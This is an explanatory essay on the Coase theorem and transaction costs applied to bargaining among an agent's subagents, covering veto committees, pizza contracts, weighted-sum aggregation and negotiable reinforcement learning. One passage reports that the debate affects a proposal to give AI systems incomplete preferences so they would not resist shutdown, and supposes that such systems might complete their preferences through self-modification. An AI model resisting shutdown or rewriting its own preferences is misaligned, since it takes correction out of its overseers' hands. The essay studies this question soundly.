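# The Coase theorem and transaction costs in bargaining among subagents

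## What the Coase theorem says and how it applies to the parts of an agent

The Coase theorem in economics holds that when the parties to a conflict have clear rights and can bargain at no cost, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Ronald Coase worked out the idea around 1960 for disputes between neighbours, such as a rancher whose cattle stray and a farmer whose crops they trample. Writers on the theory of agency have since applied it to conflicts inside a single agent, between parts that favour different actions. If such parts could also bargain at no cost, they ought to settle on efficient joint action, and some writers conclude that they would come to behave as one agent with one set of goals. Much of the disagreement is about whether the parts can bargain that freely.

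### An agent made of parts

A person at a party at eleven in the evening may have a drive toward company, which favours staying, and a drive toward rest, which favours going home. A modeller can treat each drive as a subagent, meaning a component with its own preferences and choices, and treat the person's behaviour as the result of how the subagents deal with one another. The model requires that outcomes serve each drive better or worse and that each drive has some influence over which outcome occurs, but not that a drive feels or intends anything.

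The more usual model gives the whole person a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The person picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. An agent that chooses as if it did this is coherent. The case for the model rests on coherence theorems. According to the essay *Why Subagents?*, these typically show that either a system's behaviour maximises some utility function, or the system throws away resources or leaves itself open to exploitation.

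Incomplete preferences complicate the dilemma. An agent has incomplete preferences when it neither ranks two options nor treats them as equal in value. A later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, explains how a group can have them. A market of utility-maximising traders cannot be exploited, yet the market as a whole does not maximise a utility function, because what it will accept depends on its history. The essay also reports a counterargument, that the traders would sign contracts that fill in the missing preferences. The Coase theorem is relevant because whether they would sign depends on bargaining.

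The Coase theorem's direct conclusion is that the parts will bargain to an efficient outcome, which does not prove that they form a coherent agent. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. At the party, both staying and leaving may pass this test, since each serves one drive at the other's expense. A person who stayed on Monday and left on Tuesday in identical circumstances might therefore have acted efficiently both times without being coherent, since someone with a settled ranking of the two options would not alternate.

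### Coase's argument

Economists before Coase mostly followed Arthur Pigou, who treated a harmful side effect as something that one party does to another and looked to taxes or liability to restrain the offender. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that this overlooks the harm that restraint does to the offender. One of his cases concerned a London confectioner whose heavy mortars began to disturb a doctor when the doctor built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The disturbance required both the mortars and the consulting room, and stopping the mortars would spare the doctor but harm the confectioner. On this view, harm is reciprocal, and the aim should be to avoid the more serious of the two harms. The same is true of the drives at the party, since staying late frustrates the drive toward rest and going home frustrates the drive toward company.

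Coase then asked what difference the law makes if the parties can bargain without cost. In his main example, a herd of one, two or three steers destroys one, three or six tons of a neighbour's crops each year, at a dollar a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, he must pay the farmer $3 to keep that steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to remove it, and turning down $3 costs the rancher as much as paying it. Under either rule, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it adds more than $3 to the value of the herd.

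Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a simple rule against the rancher would not. In another of Coase's cases, the farmer clears $2 a year from a field on which the cattle do $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, both gain if he pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted instead of paying for the ruined crop. Coase concluded that when the pricing system works without cost, the final result maximises the value of production and does not depend on the legal position. The parties still need to know the legal position, because otherwise they have nothing definite to trade.

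*The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) recounts that Coase first made the argument in a 1959 article on how the American government allocates radio frequencies. The journal's editor, Aaron Director, and other economists at Chicago thought the passage was mistaken, and Director urged Coase to cut it. Coase refused and defended it one evening at Director's house, before a group that included Milton Friedman and George Stigler. Stigler later described a vote of twenty to one against Coase at the start of the evening and twenty-one to none in his favour at the end, though Coase said that nobody actually voted. Stigler coined the name "Coase theorem" in the 1966 edition of his textbook *The Theory of Price*.

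Stigler's version, "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal", does not obviously resemble Coase's ranching example. Coase (1988) reconciled the two in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*. Social cost is the most that a set of resources could yield in another use. If producers' private costs equal social cost, they will take up an activity only when it yields more than the best alternative, and this maximizes the value of production. Other writers have since stated the theorem in dozens of ways, many of them inconsistent with one another, and Medema notes that no formal proof has won general acceptance.

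### Efficiency and invariance

Coase's conclusion combines two claims, usually called the efficiency thesis and the invariance thesis (Medema 2015, *The Coase Theorem at Fifty*). The first is that the parties reach an efficient outcome. The second is that they reach the same allocation of resources whoever holds the rights at first. Many statements of the theorem include only the efficiency thesis. The distinction matters for subagents because an agent that acts efficiently, but differently depending on which part starts out in charge, does not look like an agent with one utility function.

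If an outcome is inefficient, some change would benefit one party without hurting the other, and it could benefit both if they shared the gain. Parties with no transaction costs therefore have no reason to stop bargaining before they reach an efficient outcome.

Paul Samuelson objected that two bargainers who agree that a deal would produce a gain may still fail to agree on how to divide it, and that nothing in rational self-interest forbids them from walking away. In his 1988 book, Coase conceded that this could happen even if they had forever to haggle, but he expected it to be rare. People buy houses and machinery every day at prices that the market does not fully determine. Those who could never agree on terms would usually have no income, so he supposed that such stubbornness has little survival value.

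That reply applies only partly to subagents. A trader who refuses every deal goes out of business, but a drive that refuses every deal may persist, because evolution or training acts on the whole agent, which can survive with some internal waste. Selection may still weed out agents whose parts often deadlock, but that pressure is weaker than the one Coase had in mind.

Invariance also requires an assumption about how one party compensates another. Economists call this compensation a side payment, meaning a transfer of something both parties value, made to win agreement. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (Lü, 2025) reports Leonid Hurwicz's result that invariance depends on quasi-linear preferences. This means a party's utility must take the form U = v(Q) + m, where Q is the matter in dispute, v(Q) is its value to that party, and m is the quantity of some good that serves as money. Each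 additional unit of money then adds the same amount to utility, however much the party already has.

To see why the condition is needed, let the two parties' values for an action a be v₁(a) and v₂(a), both in units of money, and suppose they have agreed on an action that does not maximise the sum v₁ + v₂. Switching to the action that does would give one party more than it takes from the other, so the gainer could cover the loser's loss, add a little, and still come out ahead. Costless bargaining can therefore stop only at an action with the highest sum. That sum does not depend on how much money each party holds, and the initial right affects only who pays whom. If only one action has the highest sum, the parties choose it whichever of them starts with the right.

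Parts that always choose the action with the highest v₁ + v₂ are maximising a single function, so bargaining can make an agent coherent. When outcomes are uncertain, the parts must also agree on the probabilities and be neutral about risk in the money. Under these assumptions, invariance is most of what efficient parts need to act as one agent.

Without these conditions, the outcome can depend on which drive holds the right to decide, even though it is efficient either way. Suppose that staying at the party is worth 10 to the drive toward company. The drive toward rest has little to spare, so it would offer at most 6 to get the person home, but if it already held the right, it would require at least 12 to give the evening up. When company holds the right, rest cannot offer enough and the person stays. When rest holds the right, company cannot offer enough and the person goes home. Both outcomes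 are efficient because no further trade would help both drives. Limited wealth can also make the outcome depend on who holds the right. A drive that gains 10 from staying but has only 4 to offer cannot get the agreement of a drive that loses 6. The version of the theorem that Medema defends as logically valid therefore adds two conditions for invariance but not for efficiency: a restriction on utility functions that plays the same role as Hurwicz's, and the requirement that lack of wealth does not stop the parties from acting on the values they hold.

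Coase did not think that wealth effects would often matter. He argued that when a right is already known, people take it into account in what they pay for land, and that with costless contracts they can also provide for changes in the law, so nobody's wealth shifts. Allocating a new right does make someone richer, but he could not believe that the dispute between the doctor and the confectioner noticeably affected the demand for cakes. His argument is reasonable for a town, where one dispute is a tiny part of the economy, but it is a poor guide to a system of two or three parts. The right to decide how to spend the evening may be most of what a drive has, in which case the wealth effects would be large. The theorem's efficiency claim therefore applies to subagents more easily than its invariance claim does.

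### Ten against six

The effect of bargaining costs is easiest to see when values are fixed and the parts have a good internal currency. Suppose staying late is worth 10 to the drive toward company and −6 to the drive toward rest, and going home is worth 0 to both. The joint surplus, meaning the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, is 4. An entitlement is the initial right to decide the matter. Inside a person, it might be just a habit that determines what happens at eleven o'clock if the parts reach no agreement.

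Suppose first that bargaining has no transaction costs. If the part that wants company holds the entitlement, the person stays, because the part that wants rest would offer at most 6 for the person to leave and company would accept no less than 10. If rest holds the entitlement, the person still stays, because company can get rest's consent by offering something worth between 6 and 10, perhaps a promise of an early night tomorrow. The entitlement therefore affects whether company has to compensate rest, but not whether the person stays.

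Now suppose a deal costs 5 in total. If company holds the entitlement, the person still stays, since no deal is necessary. If rest holds it, a deal would cost 5 and gain only 4, so the person goes home. If each side bears 2.5 of the cost, company can pay at most 7.5 and rest needs at least 8.5, so no price suits both.

| Total cost of a deal | Company holds the entitlement | Rest holds the entitlement |
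|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person stays; joint gain 4 | Person stays after a deal; joint gain 4 |
| 3 | Person stays; joint gain 4 | Person stays after a deal; joint gain 1 |
| 5 | Person stays; joint gain 4 | Person goes home; joint gain 0 |

In the middle row, where the transaction cost is 3, the person takes the same action whichever part holds the entitlement, but reaching the agreement uses up three quarters of the surplus. An observer who saw only the person's behaviour would not notice this loss.

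Coase himself concluded that when transactions are costly, people rearrange rights only if the gain exceeds the cost of doing so, and the initial allocation of rights then affects how well the whole system works. In an example from his later book, every deal between the ranchers and the farmers is too expensive, but either group could prevent the crop damage on its own, the ranchers for $80 or the farmers for $50. If the ranchers are liable, they spend $80. If they are not, the farmers spend $50, and society is $30 better off. If the two figures were reversed, making the ranchers liable would be the better rule.

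An agent with costly internal bargaining would therefore do well to give each entitlement to the part that usually has more at stake, but no fixed assignment is right every time. Suppose that one night staying benefits the part that wants company by 6 and harms the part that wants rest by 10. If the part that wants company always has the right to decide, the joint loss is 4, and the parts won't make a deal to prevent it if bargaining costs 5. Another remedy is to let one part direct the others without bargaining over each action, a possibility Coase raised for business firms in 1937.

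### What a deal costs

Medema calls the bargaining result a useful fiction that Coase used to show what was wrong with Pigou's approach. Coase did not mean the world without transaction costs to describe reality, and Medema points out that roughly two thirds of the 1960 article is about a world in which coordination is costly. Writers who cite the theorem to show that an agent's parts will unite rely on the section of the article that Coase cared about least.

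Coase's list of transaction costs covers finding someone to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. In 1988 Coase endorsed a summary by Carl Dahlman, who sorted them into search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, and policing and enforcement costs. A slightly different division is helpful for the parts of an agent.

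Search and negotiation costs arise before an agreement, as the parts discover that a beneficial trade exists and settle its terms. Within a person, this process is deliberation. Someone who spends another hour deciding whether to go out for the evening has an hour less of the evening left, whichever option they choose.

After the parties agree, they need to measure what each has delivered. Inside an agent, this is the problem of credit assignment, or working out how much each part contributed to a joint result. If the person feels well the next day, the cause might be the early night, the good company or the coffee, and a deal that rewards a drive for its contribution depends on knowing which.

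Enforcement makes the parties to a bargain keep their word. For example, the part of a person that wants company might get a late night now by promising an early one tomorrow. By the next night it has already had its benefit, and no court inside the person can hold it to the bargain. If the part that wants rest can foresee this, it has no reason to accept the promise.

One has to fix the list of transaction costs before looking at the outcome. Vendrov and Stowers, in an essay that applies Coase's ideas to charity, observe that the broadest definition of a transaction cost is anything that hinders a contract between willing parties, and that this makes the theorem somewhat trivial. Any failure to agree would then count as proof of a cost. The theorem is informative about subagents only if one can identify the costs separately, for example as hours of deliberation or as promises that a part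 has broken, and then check whether deals fail where those costs are high.

### What could serve as money inside an agent

Coase's neighbours pay each other in dollars, but an agent's drives have no money. The case for invariance depends heavily on a currency whose value to each part stays constant. There are at least four candidates for such a currency among drives.

The first currency is the probability of getting one's way on some other matter. Suppose the person will toss a coin to decide whether to spend the weekend with friends or at home, and winning the toss is worth 20 to either drive. Each percentage point of probability is then worth 0.2. Company can compensate rest for tonight's loss of 6 by giving up 30 points, which lowers its own chance of winning the weekend from 50 to 20 per cent and leaves it 4 ahead. To a part that maximises expected value, the thirtieth point is worth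 exactly as much as the first, so this currency meets Hurwicz's condition better than the other three. But company starts with only 50 points and can run out. The currency also works only if the weekend matters to both drives, in a way that does not depend on what happens tonight, and the person abides by the toss.

The compensation that people seem to use most between parts of themselves is control over later decisions, as in "tonight we stay, tomorrow we rest". It requires no randomising and comes naturally to an agent with habits. But it is hard to divide into small amounts, and its value probably doesn't stay constant, since a third early night in a row is worth less than the first. It is also the form of compensation most exposed to the problem of enforcement, because it depends on a promise.

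Computing time divides much more finely, and a system can meter it exactly. In a person, the nearest equivalent is probably attention. A part with more computing time can search longer for plans that suit its ends. But the returns diminish, since the first second of search usually turns up more than the hundredth, so a part that already has plenty of time will trade some away for less in return. The rate of exchange then depends on the initial allocation, so invariance fails.

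Finally, the parts could compensate each other with reward, the signal that makes a learning system more likely to repeat what it has just done. Reward has a common unit and already exists in such systems. Unlike money, it changes the part that receives it. A drive rewarded for dropping an objection may come to object more often, and the values the parts were bargaining over will then have shifted by the next round.

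A perfect currency would still not guarantee agreement, because private information about values can block efficient bargains even when communication takes no effort. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and either value might be higher, no voluntary procedure can complete every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Most arguments about bargaining among subagents avoid this problem by assuming that the parts know one another's values.

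## The view that contracts turn the parts into one agent

The best-known argument that an agent's parts will unite assumes that they know one another's values and can make binding deals. Parts that can veto each other's choices then have a reason to sign contracts about when to use the veto. Once they have signed every contract that benefits them all, their joint choices fit a single utility function. The argument began as an objection to a 2019 claim by John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agency, that parts with vetoes could stay separate without losing anything.

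### Why nobody can exploit a committee with vetoes

Wentworth's example in *Why Subagents?* is a pizza eater who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese and likes the two together best. The eater's preferences between pepperoni and mushroom are incomplete, and the eater keeps whichever is already on the plate. A committee of two behaves the same way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and either can veto a change.

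Wentworth calls preferences consistent if they contain no cycles. He argues that any consistent preferences over a finite set of options match those of some committee that acts only by unanimous consent. Constructing the committee requires a set of rankings such that the agent prefers B to A exactly when every ranking places B higher. Each ranking serves as one member's utility function. The pizza eater's preferences require a committee of two, and more complicated preferences may require more members.

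An outsider could exploit such a committee only by leading it through a series of trades to a position it likes less than its starting point. But the committee accepts only trades that leave each member at least as well off as before, so no series of accepted trades can end in such a position.

Wentworth's main real example was financial markets. The distribution of wealth among traders is a hidden variable, and a market can hold different portfolios at the same prices depending on which traders grew rich earlier. Traders never spontaneously give their wealth away to restore an earlier distribution, so the market has no preference between distributions. Wentworth also hypothesised that human behaviour, which depends heavily on history, comes close to the choices of a committee. He left open how to extend his argument to uncertain outcomes.

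### The gains that vetoes leave behind

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected that a group can be safe from exploitation and still pass up gains. He published the exchange as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, and Wentworth told him that it did not importantly misrepresent his views. In one of Soares's examples, an outsider offers a two-person market a deal under which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice vetoes it. Bob then vetoes a second deal, under which Alice gains $3 and he loses $1. Accepting both deals would have left each of them $2 richer.

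Coase's neighbours would have accepted even the first deal, because Bob could have paid Alice $2 for her consent and kept $1. The veto rule loses the money only because it limits the parties to yes or no. Wentworth came to agree that contracts would prevent such losses and unite the traders. In 2023, he and David Lorell wrote up Soares's argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, which they describe as an intuitive sketch for others to make rigorous.

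### The pizza contract

In their example, John and David must share a pizza, and someone occasionally offers to replace it with another. They accept only if both prefer the new one. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

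John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness: a group prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. No utility function can represent it. If having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, so those two would be equal even though both people prefer pepperoni.

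Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on changes from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his veto on changes from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will be offered anchovy if they start with mushroom and pepperoni if they start with anchovy. Without the contract, one of them vetoes either change, so they keep what they have, which gives David an expected utility of 2 and John 1.5. With the contract, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which gives David 2.5 and John 2. Each gains 0.5 because the contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer.

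The same contract can fail if the odds are uneven. Suppose they start with mushroom only 20 per cent of the time and anchovy 80 per cent. David then gives up anchovy far more often than he receives it. If both waive their vetoes, John gains 1.4 and David loses 0.4, so David will not sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John waives his veto for certain, while a random draw at the time of signing determines whether David waives his, with a probability of 0.25. The pair then swaps anchovy for pepperoni in a quarter of the 80 per cent of cases that start with anchovy, which is 20 per cent of all cases. They swap mushroom for anchovy in another 20 per cent, so the chance of anchovy stays at 80 per cent. The 20 per cent chance of mushroom becomes a 20 per cent chance of pepperoni, and each person gains 0.2.

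Other probabilities would also work. David gains if he waives his veto with a probability below 0.5, and John gains if that probability is above 0.125. Within this range they have opposite interests, so they still have to bargain over the exact figure. Randomising makes a deal possible without money, but if each person gains 0.2, the total gain is only 0.4, compared with 1 from a full waiver. John could afford to compensate David for a full waiver if they had a currency.

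The contract also depends on uncertainty about the future, because both people must sign while each still has something to gain. If the pair always started with anchovy, the contract would only make David worse off, so he would keep his veto.

### How contracts lead to a utility function

The pizza contract removes one instance of strong incompleteness. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever a group's preferences are strongly incomplete, some randomised contract of this kind shifts probability from an option that every part likes less to one that every part likes more. The parts therefore have a reason to change the group's preferences, which are stable only when no strong incompleteness remains.

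A group without strong incompleteness has a utility function, which one can construct by sorting the options into ranked sets. Each option starts in its own set, and two sets are merged whenever the group has no preference between any option in one and any option in the other. Once no more sets can merge, the group prefers at least one option in one of any two sets to some option in the other. Without strong incompleteness, it must then prefer every option in the first set to every option in the second. The sets therefore form a ranking, and an option's utility can be its set's place in that ranking.

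The randomised pizza contract fits this pattern whatever the outcome of the draw. If David waives his veto, the group prefers pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom. If he keeps it, the group prefers both pepperoni and anchovy to mushroom and never swaps between pepperoni and anchovy, so a utility function can give those two the same value.

Wentworth and Lorell claim only that an improvement exists, not that this type of contract is the best one available. They conclude that a group's preferences could remain strongly incomplete only if bargaining broke down. They also challenge economists who doubt that a market behaves like a single representative agent, arguing that anyone who arranged the missing contracts could charge a share of the gains. In the uneven pizza case, a broker could take almost 0.2 from each person and both would still sign. Critics reply that an agent can adopt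 a decision rule that avoids such losses without completing its preferences, and that a signing cost larger than the gain would leave the vetoes in place.

Wentworth and Lorell wrote the essay because the dispute affects a proposal by Elliott Thornley to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down. If agents tend to complete their preferences by contract or by modifying themselves, such a system's preferences might not stay incomplete.

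### Efficient bargains maximise a weighted sum

Coherence requires consistent choices between gambles as well as a ranking of toppings. An older result in economics covers gambles too. If the parts have the same beliefs and can randomise between plans, any efficient bargain maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with non-negative weights.

The proof is geometric. Each possible plan is a point on a graph, with one part's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The parts can reach any point on the line between two plans by tossing a weighted coin to choose between them, so the reachable points form a solid shape with no dents. An efficient plan lies on the upper right edge. Because the shape has no dents, a straight line can touch it at that point with the whole shape on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights, and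 no reachable plan has a higher weighted sum of expected utilities than the efficient plan. With more than two parts, the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane, which is why economists speak of a supporting hyperplane.

The uneven pizza case shows how this works. The right-hand column of the table gives David's utility twice the weight of John's.

| Contract | David | John | 2 × David + John |
|---|---|---|---|
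| Both keep their vetoes | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Only John waives | 3.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Only David waives | 1.8 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Both waive | 2.2 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| John waives, David waives with probability 0.25 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 7.0 |

At these weights, anchovy and pepperoni are both worth 7 and mushroom is worth 4. A single agent with this utility function would always trade mushroom for anchovy and would be indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, so the random draw affects only a choice between options it values equally. Keeping both vetoes is not optimal at these or any other weights, because the randomised contract is better for both people.

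The weighted sum goes back to John Harsanyi, who proposed it as a foundation for utilitarian ethics in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) explain, Harsanyi assumed that the individuals and an observer who judges for society all maximise expected utility, and that the observer respects unanimous preferences. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem has little bearing on social ethics. His criticism matters less for subagents, because their weights describe the result of a bargain and need not be fair. A greater difficulty is that Harsanyi assumed the observer was coherent, while the dispute about subagents is over whether the group is coherent at all. The geometric proof doesn't need this assumption, because in it the parts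 choose one efficient plan for everything they will do.

The parts do need to settle everything in one plan. If they bargain over each choice separately, they may use different weights each time, and the group then loses money, as Alice and Bob did. No fixed weights would lead a single agent to refuse both deals, because refusing the first makes sense only if Alice's dollars count more than three times as much as Bob's, and refusing the second only if Bob's count more than three times as much as Alice's.

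### When the parts have different beliefs

The weighted-sum result must be modified if the parts disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) is about two parties who jointly own a machine and must agree in advance on how it will act. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the problem with a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If their robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

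Both people prefer the second plan, but a robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot carry it out. Once the robot has seen the cake, the colour affects nobody's utility, so fixed weights give it no reason to treat red and green differently. Critch and Russell also show that breaking ties by colour does not solve this, since one person would still expect at most 20.

The efficient plan needs weights that change. At each step, the robot picks the action that maximises

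w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

where w is a party's starting weight, P is the probability that the party's beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed, and E is the utility that the party expects from the action. Suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Giving it all to Alice scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, halving it scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. In effect the parties have made a bet, and whoever predicts better gains influence. If their beliefs are the same, P is the same for both, the weights never change, and Harsanyi's formula returns.

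In a person at a party, for example, the drive toward rest might predict that a late night will lead to a miserable morning, while the drive toward company predicts no ill effects. Under such an agreement, if the morning is miserable, rest gains influence over later choices, including ones unrelated to sleep.

Whether this is still one agent depends on what beliefs we allow it to have. Critch proves that an efficient plan is also the best plan for a single agent that imagines a hidden coin toss deciding which party is right, both about how the world works and about which utility to pursue. Such an agent treats evidence about the world as evidence about what to value. Critch concedes that this is an unnatural way to combine facts and values, but suggests that to a person it might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question. The parts can therefore act as one expected-utility maximiser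 even when their beliefs differ, but that maximiser cannot keep fixed weights on their original goals.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the rule as it moves across a grid representing a frozen lake. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 0.2 probability of slipping. In a run where every move succeeded, the agent headed for goal 2 at first, then turned toward goal 1 after eight moves. The second party had assigned eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, so its weight relative to the first party's had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value. In a run on a slippery lake, the first move slipped, which the first party had considered impossible,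 so that party's weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

The designers built the rule into the experiment, so the experiment is not evidence that separate parties would agree to it. It does show why one of them might later regret agreeing. Desai and colleagues used 100 simulated runs from each position to estimate what the losing party would expect to receive. In the first case, the second party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues note that a party whose expectations fall this way may be tempted to stop cooperating.

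### What the argument leaves open

Wentworth and Lorell identify an inconsistency in their own model. When an offer arrives, the parts consider only whether the new pizza is better than the current one, but when they sign the contract they consider future offers. The difference makes sense if something other than the parts sets the preferences in advance, such as a designer, evolution or the training of a neural network. That would also remove the difficulty that the committee in Wentworth's first essay may be only a mathematical description, with no members to sign a contract. Even then, evolution or training could complete the preferences without negotiation, but only if incomplete preferences harm the whole agent enough for selection to act on them.

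Alternatively, the parts could look ahead in every choice and judge a pizza partly by what they could trade it for later. Mushroom pizza may be valuable while there are vegetarians around to offer sausage for it, but lose that value as time runs out or as the vegetarians turn out to be few. A contract based on today's values would soon be out of date, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the parts might have to commit to a policy that responds to new information.

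Critch's theorem deals with this problem because his parties choose a policy that covers every sequence of observations. But the parts must then be able to compare all such policies and stick to the one they choose, which requires far more of them than waiving a veto does.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem does not determine which bargain the parts will reach. Critch points out that a policy that serves only one party is efficient, but the other party would never accept it. Each compares an offer with what it would get if talks failed. In the uneven pizza case, the contract under which only John waives his veto has the highest weighted sum in the table, but it gives John 1.0, less than the 1.2 he gets with no contract. Critch adds that parties may exaggerate how well they would do without a deal to win a larger weight. The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other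 believes. If one has seen evidence that the other has not, they may want to trade information before settling on a policy.

### A causal test for whether a group is one agent

These arguments predict what parts would do under ideal conditions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a way to check whether an actual group behaves as one agent. Under its criterion, a group does so if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does.

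Applying the criterion requires a detailed model of the members, a simpler model that treats the group as a single agent, and a rule for translating changes in the detailed model, such as a change in some members' preferences, into changes in the simple one. The simple model is valid if it predicts the same group behaviour as the detailed model after every change that the rule covers, so matching past behaviour is not enough. Anything counts as rational if its goal gives every outcome the same value. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances.

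One example from Jørgensen and colleagues is a common design for learning systems, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic aims to predict accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself, but the researchers prove for a one-step version that the pair is equivalent to a single agent that maximises reward. The components act as one agent without bargaining because of how the designer connected their goals, so a contract is not the only way to unite an agent's parts.

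Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, each country voting on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model that treated each country as one agent could predict the new pollution levels. For comparison, they used a baseline that always predicted the level from before the changes. The outcome depended heavily on the voting system:

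| Voting system | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves system, citizens report how much each outcome is worth to them, the country picks the outcome with the highest total, and citizens pay for the losses their votes impose on others. This comes close to Coase's ideal of parties who act on their joint surplus. The one-agent model reduced the error by 95 per cent under this system, but did worse than the baseline when a randomly chosen citizen decided for the country.

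The simulation is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues chose simplicity over realism. They gave the countries utility functions of the same form as the citizens' own, which probably made the one-agent model easier to fit. Median voting has no side payments and ignores how strongly people feel, so it can reject a change that would benefit a minority far more than it would harm the majority. Yet even under median voting, the one-agent model reduced the error by 89 per cent. A group can therefore be predictable as a single agent even if its members fail to realise much of their joint surplus.

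## The view that transaction costs keep the parts separate

The parts may not sign a contract that would benefit them all, because reaching agreement takes time, attention or computation. If that effort outweighs the benefit, the parts keep their vetoes and the agent still has no single utility function. One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* asked whether the parts might dislike making deals enough to leave their preferences incomplete.

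On this view, an agent is a coalition whose members have settled some matters and left others open. Adding transaction costs to Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract illustrates which matters they would settle, though the arithmetic is not a published theorem.

### A cost of signing

Suppose that John and David must each give up 0.3 units of utility to sign a randomised contract, perhaps because the pizza gets cold while they negotiate. When they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, the contract is worth 0.5 to each, so both sign and gain 0.2. When they start with anchovy 80 per cent of the time, the contract is worth only 0.2 to each. Signing would leave both 0.1 worse off, so they keep their vetoes.

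Changing the odds in the contract does not help. David gains more than 0.3 only if he waives his veto with a probability below 0.125, and John does so only if that probability is above 0.3125. The original probability of 0.25 already maximizes the smaller of the two gains. David and John therefore keep their vetoes whenever the transaction cost of signing is more than 0.2 for each of them.

A currency would make the deal worthwhile for both. If both waive their vetoes completely, John gains 1.4 and David loses 0.4. John could then pay David 0.9, leaving each 0.5 better off before the signing cost and 0.2 better off after it. A signing cost may thus keep parts separate when they have no currency, even if they would make the deal with one.

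Signing costs also explain why a broker might not arrange the missing contracts for a fee. In the uneven case, a broker who covered both signing costs would spend 0.6 to earn at most 0.4. Wentworth and Lorell expect that most of the work in practice would be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to laypeople, and marketing them. Economists would class much of that work as search and information costs. A broker might still profit by selling one design to many customers.

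### Contracts that the parts can reuse

The parts of an agent can spread costs in a similar way, by agreeing on a clause that settles every future choice of the same kind. If a clause costs each part 1 to negotiate and is worth 0.2 to each part per use, they break even after five uses and gain from every use after that. In general, a clause that costs c and yields g per use is worth negotiating if the parts use it more than c/g times.

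| Gain to each part per use | Uses needed to come out ahead, if the clause costs 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |

The parts rarely know how often a choice will recur, but they can estimate it. If each occasion has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, they can expect ten uses, so the clause worth 0.2 per use yields 2 on average. If the chance is 75 per cent, they can expect four uses and a yield of 0.8, which does not cover the cost.

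A person's drives toward company and rest might clash every Friday night. A rule such as "home by midnight" would soon be worth the effort of settling on it. The same drives might clash only once over whether to take a night train to a friend's concert, and the person might decide that by mood or by whatever they did last. Preferences would therefore become complete for frequent, high-stakes choices and stay incomplete for rare ones, unless a single occasion mattered enough to justify a deal.

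An agent like this loses little on any one unsigned deal. If the parts turn down a contract because each one's transaction cost would exceed its gain, each forgoes less than that cost. The bound is weaker without side payments because it then covers only the part that refuses. When David refuses to waive his veto completely, he avoids a loss of 0.4 but deprives John of a gain of 1.4.

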